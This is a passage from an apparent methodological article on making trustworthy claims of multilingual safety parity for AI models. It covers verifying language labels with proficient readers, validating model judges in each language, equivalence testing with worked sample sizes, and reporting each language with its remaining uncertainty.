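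More than half of the gap came from the scoring program, which did not correctly parse French number formats such as 2.000 for two thousand. Fixing this raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. The English score rose by 2 points because some of the original questions were also unclear. The gap fell from 17.6 points to 1.2.

The method is biased towards small gaps. Peter and colleagues looked for bad translations among questions that most of the strong models had failed, and revised those questions until models could solve them. This finds errors that lower a language's score but not errors that raise it. The number-format fix does not have this bias, and it alone accounts for most of the change in French.

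Some gaps remained after the corrections. On Swahili, the smaller model GPT OSS 20B was 22 points behind its English score before the corrections and 18.4 points behind afterwards. The errors in MGSM mostly exaggerated the gaps, but English prompts mislabelled as a low-resource language would hide a gap, so correcting the labels in a safety test could make the measured gap wider.

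## A protocol for a trustworthy parity claim

An evaluator can correct a measured gap for label errors only after learning how many labels are wrong, and by then fixing the prompts is often easier. The protocol below therefore puts most of the checking before the comparison.

Parts of the protocol come from published guidance. The International Test Commission, which writes standards for psychological and educational tests, issued the *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017), which has 18 guidelines for adapting a test to another language. *The Test Adaptation Reporting Standards (TARES)* (2024), from the same organisation, adds a 43-item checklist of what authors should report about a translated test. For AI, the closest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a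 July brief from an industry body of leading AI developers (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It recommends reporting results by language, dialect and script, and validating model judges in each language. But it gives no sample sizes or parity margin, and it doesn't cover how to confirm that a text is in its labelled language. Those parts of the protocol follow from the errors described so far, and the table marks them as derived.

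| Step | Error it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the variety, script and population, and define the rate | Comparing different populations or outcomes under one name | Published; the rule for answers in another language is derived |
| 2. Record where each prompt came from and who labelled it | Losing failed translations, or being unable to trace a bad label | Published |
| 3. Have proficient readers check the labels | Testing text in the wrong language | Human review is published; the codes and sample sizes are derived |
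| 4. Use LID tools to sort text for readers | Discarding short or informal text that a tool fails to recognise | Derived |
| 5. Check the judge against people in each language | Mistaking the judge's errors for a safety gap | Published; the sampling plan is derived |
| 6. Fix a margin and run an equivalence test | Treating a test that was too small to find a gap as evidence of parity | Standard statistics; the worked figures are derived |
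| 7. Report each language with its remaining uncertainty | Hiding a weak language in an average | Separate reporting is published; the bounds are derived |
| 8. Make no claim without a proficient reader | Reassuring people on the strength of an unconfirmed label | Derived |

### 1. Name the variety and define the rate

Under TARES, authors describe the people a translated test is for, including their language and culture. In a safety test, "Shona" might mean Shona as typed by adults in Zimbabwe, in Latin letters and excluding Ndau. "Arabic" might become Moroccan Arabic in Arabic script, with a separate row for Latin letters. The evaluator must also decide whether prompts that mix Shona and English belong in the Shona row. If the intended users normally mix the two, a test without such prompts would cover a kind of Shona that few of them type.

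The definition of the unsafe-response rate has to specify how to count answers that are neither harmful nor refusals. Suppose a model responds to 1,250 Shona prompts with 40 harmful answers, 900 refusals and 310 replies that don't address the prompt. Its unsafe-response rate is 3.2% if only harmful answers count, but 28% if everything except a refusal counts. Publishing all three counts lets readers calculate either rate.

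For most purposes, it is best to count every harmful answer to a Shona prompt, whatever its language, and to report the share of answers in Shona next to the harmful-answer rate. A wrong language label on an answer then doesn't affect whether that answer counts in the Shona row. If the claim is instead about the safety of the model's Shona text, the language label on every response matters.

The Frontier Model Forum also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product, because the product's extra filters can fail in some languages even if the model does not. Anyone claiming parity has to specify whether the claim covers the model or the product.

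### 2. Record where each prompt came from

An evaluator who finds a Kinyarwanda prompt in the Shona set needs to know how it got there and which other prompts came the same way. Under TARES, authors report who translated the test, whether they used AI, and each step and check in the procedure. Writing only "back-translation" (translating a text back into its original language to compare it with the original) is too vague because teams do this in different ways. Authors who lack some of this information can say so.

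*Documenting Survey Translation* (Behr et al., 2020) summarises TRAPD, a more thorough procedure that survey researchers often use. Two people translate each question independently, a reviewer reconciles the two versions with them, and someone makes the final decisions. Members of the target population then try out the questionnaire, and the team documents the translation. If the translators and the reviewer are proficient readers of the named variety, this procedure also confirms the language label.

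The record should include failed translations. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, used GPT-5-mini to translate two sets of safety prompts and conversations into 11 languages. Of 6,820 intended translations, 978 failed automatic checks. A first round of repairs left 586 failures, and later rounds reduced these to four. If the team had deleted the failures after the first round, every remaining translation would have passed the checks, but about one in twelve of the intended translations would have been missing.

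Such losses can distort a safety gap because they may not be random. In a trial run, some translation models refused to translate harmful requests. Deleting those items only from the translated sets would leave the English set with more of the most dangerous requests.

A more basic choice is whether to translate prompts at all. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) recommend prompts originally written in the target language. They translated 250 such prompts in each of five languages into another language and back, then compared two models on both versions. One model's average lead in a judge's preferences grew from 0.18 on the original prompts to 0.32 on the translated ones, where 1 would mean winning every comparison. The experiment measured general answer quality rather than safety, but it shows that translation can favour one model over another.

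The Frontier Model Forum also favours prompts written by native speakers, because a translated English list omits harms that have no English counterpart. But if the Shona and English prompts cover different topics, a gap in results may come from the topics rather than the language. An evaluator can use carefully translated prompts for the parity claim and report results on natively written ones separately.

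### 3. Have proficient readers check the labels

Readers take random samples of prompts and responses and give each item one of five codes:

- **In the named variety**.
- **Wrong language**, with the name of the language if the reader knows it. Ndau goes here if the definition of Shona excludes it.
- **Mixed**, with the languages involved. The definition of the variety determines whether the item counts as correct.
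- **Valid in several languages**. This counts as correct if the named variety is one of them, so a Slovak sentence that is also good Czech stays in the Slovak row.
- **Undecidable**, for text that is too short or too badly garbled to label. The evaluator counts these items as errors when calculating the worst case.

The readers should not see the label a program gave the text, because it could influence them. Mixing in unmarked sentences from neighbouring languages helps to test the readers, since one who accepts Kinyarwanda as Shona is not proficient enough for the task. A second reader should repeat part of the work to show how often the codes depend on the reader's judgment.

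Even a perfect sample leaves some doubt. If a share *e* of all items is mislabelled, the chance that *n* random items are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The largest *e* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

At 95% confidence, the upper limit is 3.0% for 100 items and 1.0% for 300. Medical researchers use the same calculation when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. For samples of more than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the "rule of three", a shortcut that puts the upper limit at about 3/*n*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limits are 4.5% for 100 items and 1.5% for 300.

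The limits are higher if readers find errors. The table shows the largest share of wrong labels that is plausible at 95% confidence.

| Errors found | In 100 items | In 300 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 3.5% |

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If a sample of 100 items contains no mislabelled items but only 20 short refusals, up to 14% of all short refusals could still be mislabelled. An evaluator should therefore sample refusals and longer answers separately.

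These limits are large compared with a narrow parity margin. If 3% of the prompts are not in Shona, and the model would have failed on all the Shona prompts that should have been in their place, the true failure rate could be up to three points higher than the measured one, which is more than a 2-point margin. Even a sample of 300 with no mislabelled prompts could leave one point of doubt, or half the margin.

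Reading every prompt is better. At ten seconds each, 1,250 prompts take about three and a half hours, and the evaluator can correct the bad ones before testing any model. The evaluator can then reuse the checked set for every later model, whereas each model's responses need a new check.

### 4. Use automatic labels to sort text for readers

LID tools are still useful for finding the items most likely to be wrong. Al Sahili and colleagues ran one on their full collection, which also included other safety prompts and mathematics problems. It flagged 274 translations, or 1.2%, as still in English, although they had passed the earlier checks. Most were from XSTest, a set of short questions, where the tool flagged 3.6% of the translations. The team marked these items in the published data and excluded them from comparisons between languages, so anyone can see what is missing. No reader had confirmed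 the flags, and some could be false alarms because the questions are short.

The same study shows why a check on meaning can't replace a check on language. A language model compared the XSTest translations with the English originals and rated 99.7% of them as keeping the original intent. If the flags were right, the model must have passed nearly all of the prompts that were still in English, because an untranslated prompt keeps its intent.

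To use a tool this way with 1,250 responses, an evaluator first separates the ones the tool labelled as another language or with low confidence. If there are 150 of these, a reader checks them all, along with a random 300 of the other 1,100. If the 300 contain no errors, no more than about ten of the remaining responses are likely to be mislabelled. The reader has checked 450 responses instead of 1,250, and the tool has not removed any responses.

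How much reading this saves depends on how well the tool handles the text. Before relying on it, the evaluator should have a reader label a few hundred responses from the models under test, including their usual refusals, and compare the tool's labels with the reader's. The trial should also include text in languages that the tool might confuse with Shona.

### 5. Check the judge in each language

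Researchers often check a model judge only in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used language models to grade text in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. But one team built a judge for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English, and another had three models grade answers in Yoruba with no human check. The only sub-Saharan African languages in the 33 papers were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.

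The survey recommends validating a judge in each language and documenting the human graders' language skills and expertise. Scores from a grader who does not know the dialect may be a poor standard for checking the judge. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) describes a check for Indian languages in which two native speakers used the same scoring guide as the judge. The judge agreed with them more often when choosing between safe and unsafe than when using a finer scale, so the two-way choice is the better basis for a parity claim.

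A single agreement score is not enough because it doesn't show whether the judge misses harmful answers or flags harmless ones. When harmful answers are rare, a simple random sample gives little information about how often the judge misses them. If 3% of answers are harmful, a sample of 300 contains only about nine harmful answers.

A better plan is to have people read every answer the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the judge flags 38 of 1,250 answers, or 3.0%, and people agree with all 38. They then read 300 of the other 1,212 and find nothing harmful. Up to about 1% of the 1,212, or 12 answers, could still be harmful, so the true rate could be as high as 4%. People need to check the English answers too, because an error in either language changes the gap between them.

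### 6. Fix a margin and test for equivalence

The margin should depend on how many extra harmful answers would be acceptable. The evaluator has to set it before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a margin just wide enough to pass.

Margins from other kinds of test can be far too wide for safety evaluations. *NOLLI* (2026) compares 12 models on English and Korean puzzles with a margin of 10 percentage points. That may be reasonable for puzzles, but a model with an unsafe-response rate of 3% in English could have a rate of 13% in Korean and still pass. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the differences between its main groups of models were at least six times as large, and it also reports results for 3 and 7 points. If the English rate is 3%, even a 2-point margin allows a rate of 5% in the other language,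 which is two-thirds higher.

The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). With a margin of 2 points, one test checks whether the data rule out a gap of 2 points or more in one direction, and the other checks the opposite direction. The evaluator can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. This shifts the burden of proof to whoever claims equivalence, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains. In practice, the evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap, because each test allows a 5% chance of error, and checks that the whole interval lies inside the margin. *M-GATE* (2026) does this to test whether a model setting affects scores in six languages.

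**How many prompts this takes.** Suppose the true rate is 3% in both languages, the margin is 2 points, and the evaluator uses different prompts in each language, so the two groups are independent. To have an 80% chance of showing parity, the number of prompts needed per language is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.02² ≈ 1,250

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error allowed in each test, and the 1.282 comes from the 80% chance of success. The term 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 measures how much the gap varies by chance, and 0.02 is the margin. The table gives approximate numbers of prompts per language for other cases.

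| Margin | 3% unsafe in both languages | 10% unsafe in both languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5,000 | 15,400 |
| 2 points | 1,250 | 3,850 |
| 3 points | 550 | 1,700 |
| 5 points | 200 | 620 |

The smallest of these numbers is only a rough guide, since 200 prompts would produce about six unsafe responses.

Suppose a model is tested on 1,250 prompts per language and gives 38 unsafe responses in English and 44 in Shona. The gap is 0.5 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.7 to 1.7, so the result supports parity. With 56 unsafe responses in Shona, the gap would be 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.7. That interval extends too far from zero to support parity, even though the difference would not be significant in a conventional test (*p* ≈ 0.06).

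Many existing tests are too small to show parity within a narrow margin. Kreutzer and colleagues found in *Déjà Vu* that most multilingual test sets for generated text have fewer than 500 prompts per language. With 500 prompts and a true rate of 3% in both languages, the chance of showing parity within 2 points is about 17%. With fewer than about 400 prompts, the interval extends beyond the margin even if the measured rates are identical. Collecting ten answers to each prompt helps less than using ten times as many prompts, because a model's answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

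The calculation also assumes that the true rates are equal. If they were 3% and 4%, which is still parity under a 2-point margin, the evaluator would need about 4,200 prompts per language. An evaluator who only wants to show that Shona is no more than 2 points *less* safe than English needs only one of the two tests. With equal true rates, about 900 prompts would be enough.

Most multilingual safety tests use translations of the same prompts, which allows a paired comparison. Prompts that get safe responses in both languages, or unsafe responses in both, contribute nothing to the gap. The uncertainty comes from prompts with different outcomes in the two languages.

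At a failure rate of 3% in each language, 5.8% of prompts would have different outcomes in the two languages if failures were independent, and pairing would not reduce the number of prompts needed. If half of the prompts that fail in English also fail in Shona, only 3% have different outcomes, and about 640 pairs are enough instead of 1,250 prompts per language. The evaluator can't know the overlap without a pilot test, so 1,250 is the safer number to plan for.

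In *NOLLI*, a paired analysis of 900 puzzles per model found a significant difference between English and Korean for four of the 12 models. The differences were at most 4.8 points, so all 12 models still met the 10-point margin. A significant gap can therefore still count as parity under the stated margin.

Pairing also means that if a Shona prompt turns out to be in the wrong language and can't be fixed in time, the evaluator has to remove both it and its English version from the paired comparison, and report how many pairs were lost. The result applies only to requests like those on the translated list.

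A claim of parity in ten languages requires all ten to pass. If each has an 80% chance of passing and the results are roughly independent, the chance that all ten pass is about 11%. Raising that to 80% would take about 2,250 prompts per language instead of 1,250. An evaluator who instead claims parity only for the languages that passed needs a stricter test for each, because more comparisons make it more likely that one passes by luck.

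### 7. Report each language with its remaining uncertainty

The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script, type of harm, and method of eliciting answers, along with how often graders disagreed. It advises against a single overall score. For a parity claim, each row of results also needs the number of prompts planned, the number that readers confirmed, the language of the answers, and the limits on any remaining errors.

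Those limits can change the conclusion. In the example with 38 unsafe responses in English and 44 in Shona, the upper end of the interval for the gap was 1.7 points. Suppose readers had confirmed every prompt and graded every English answer, but had checked only a sample of 300 of the Shona answers that the judge called safe. Unsafe answers that the judge missed could then raise the Shona rate by as much as about one point, and the gap could be as large as 2.7 points. To claim parity within 2 points, people would have to read more of the Shona answers.

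Adding the worst cases together like this is cautious, since the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. An evaluator who has measured the errors more precisely can use narrower limits, but should publish the measurements.

If readers have confirmed only some of the prompts, the evaluator can report the rate for those and bounds on the rate for the full intended set. Unlike a note saying "some items excluded", the bounds show how much the unconfirmed prompts could change the result.

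### 8. Make no parity claim without a reader

If no proficient reader of a language was available, the evaluator should say so in the row and not claim parity. Al Sahili and colleagues follow a similar rule in their plan for human review, which does not count a missing review as a successful one. The table shows what an evaluator could claim about Shona at each level of checking.

| Checks completed | Permissible claim |
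|---|---|
| Nobody has read the prompts | How the model responded to the output of a translation program set to Shona |
| An LID tool or language model has confirmed the labels | The same, with the tool's name and its accuracy on similar Shona text, if known |
| Readers found no errors in 100 random prompts | At most about 3% of the prompts are likely to be mislabelled; the unsafe-response rate is the judge's estimate |
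| Readers have confirmed every prompt, but nobody has checked the judge in Shona | The prompts are in Shona; the rate is still the judge's estimate |
| Readers have confirmed the prompts and checked the judge, but the interval or the error limits extend beyond the margin | The measured gap and its uncertainty, with no claim of parity |
| The same checks are complete, and the interval stays inside the margin after allowing for remaining errors | Parity within that margin, for this model version, variety, script and kind of request |

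Reporting a danger takes less checking than claiming parity. If a model answers a badly translated prompt with working instructions for committing a crime, the answer is harmful whatever language the prompt is in. An evaluator can publish that finding without knowing the unsafe-response rate in Shona.

### Readers, cost and harmful text

Proficient readers are hard to find for many languages, but checking a label takes much less expertise than grading an answer about nerve agents. The Frontier Model Forum wants graders for the highest-risk subjects to have both native fluency and technical knowledge, and few people have both. A label check needs only a proficient reader. The 2021 audit found volunteers for about 70 languages and CommonLID for 109 varieties, so a shortage of readers is a weak reason to skip the check in Hindi or Yoruba.

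Even so, human review often doesn't get done. Al Sahili and colleagues planned to have people review 15 items in each of 11 languages, including French and Spanish, but had no verified results when they published. If all 15 items in a language had been correct, up to 18% of the rest could still have been wrong.

Nobody will complete the full protocol soon for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. The Frontier Model Forum's brief suggests tiers, with full testing in priority languages, basic testing in others, and a minimum level of safety plus research for low-resource ones. This is a sensible way to divide limited effort, provided that the published table shows each language's tier. The brief recommends wider coverage when testing for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), because an attacker can choose any language. These tests are meant to find weaknesses,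 so they can be useful even in languages for which no parity claim is made.

The cost is moderate for one model. Reading 1,250 prompts at ten seconds each and 1,250 answers at 30 seconds each takes about 14 hours per language, not counting any second reading. *IndicSafeEval* reports paying its annotators ₹37,200 a month. At that salary, 14 hours of a 160-hour month would cost about ₹3,300. Recruiting and training readers would cost extra, and readers would have to check a new set of answers for every model. Machine translation is cheap enough to leave most of the budget for readers. Al Sahili and colleagues estimated about $97 for more than 23,000 translations, excluding repairs.

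Readers also have to see disturbing text. The Frontier Model Forum advises planning protections for them in advance, and warns that dangerous technical details could leak through translators and annotation platforms. An evaluator can reduce both risks by checking language separately from grading harm. The first few lines are often enough to identify an answer's language, so most readers don't need to see the instructions further down. Reading only those lines can miss an answer that switches language halfway through, so a smaller group, with suitable training and support, would have to read some answers in full.

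### Disputed boundaries and better tools

Where the boundary between two languages is disputed, as with Ndau and Shona, the readers can mark the items it affects, and the evaluator can calculate the gap with and without them. If both results are inside the margin, the claim holds either way. If only one result is inside the margin, the evaluator has to state which definition of the language the claim depends on.

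Better LID tools and model judges will probably reduce how much evaluators have to read. Once a tool has done well on several hundred Shona chatbot answers, later evaluators of similar models could read smaller samples. They would still need some new checks, because a model may start refusing in words that are new to the tool.

Someone also has to show that the better tool works in Shona, which requires Shona text with trustworthy labels. Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence, because both may have learned from the same mislabelled web pages. According to the survey of model judges, judges also tend to overrate text from their own model. In a language that only a few models handle well, an evaluator may have no independent judge.
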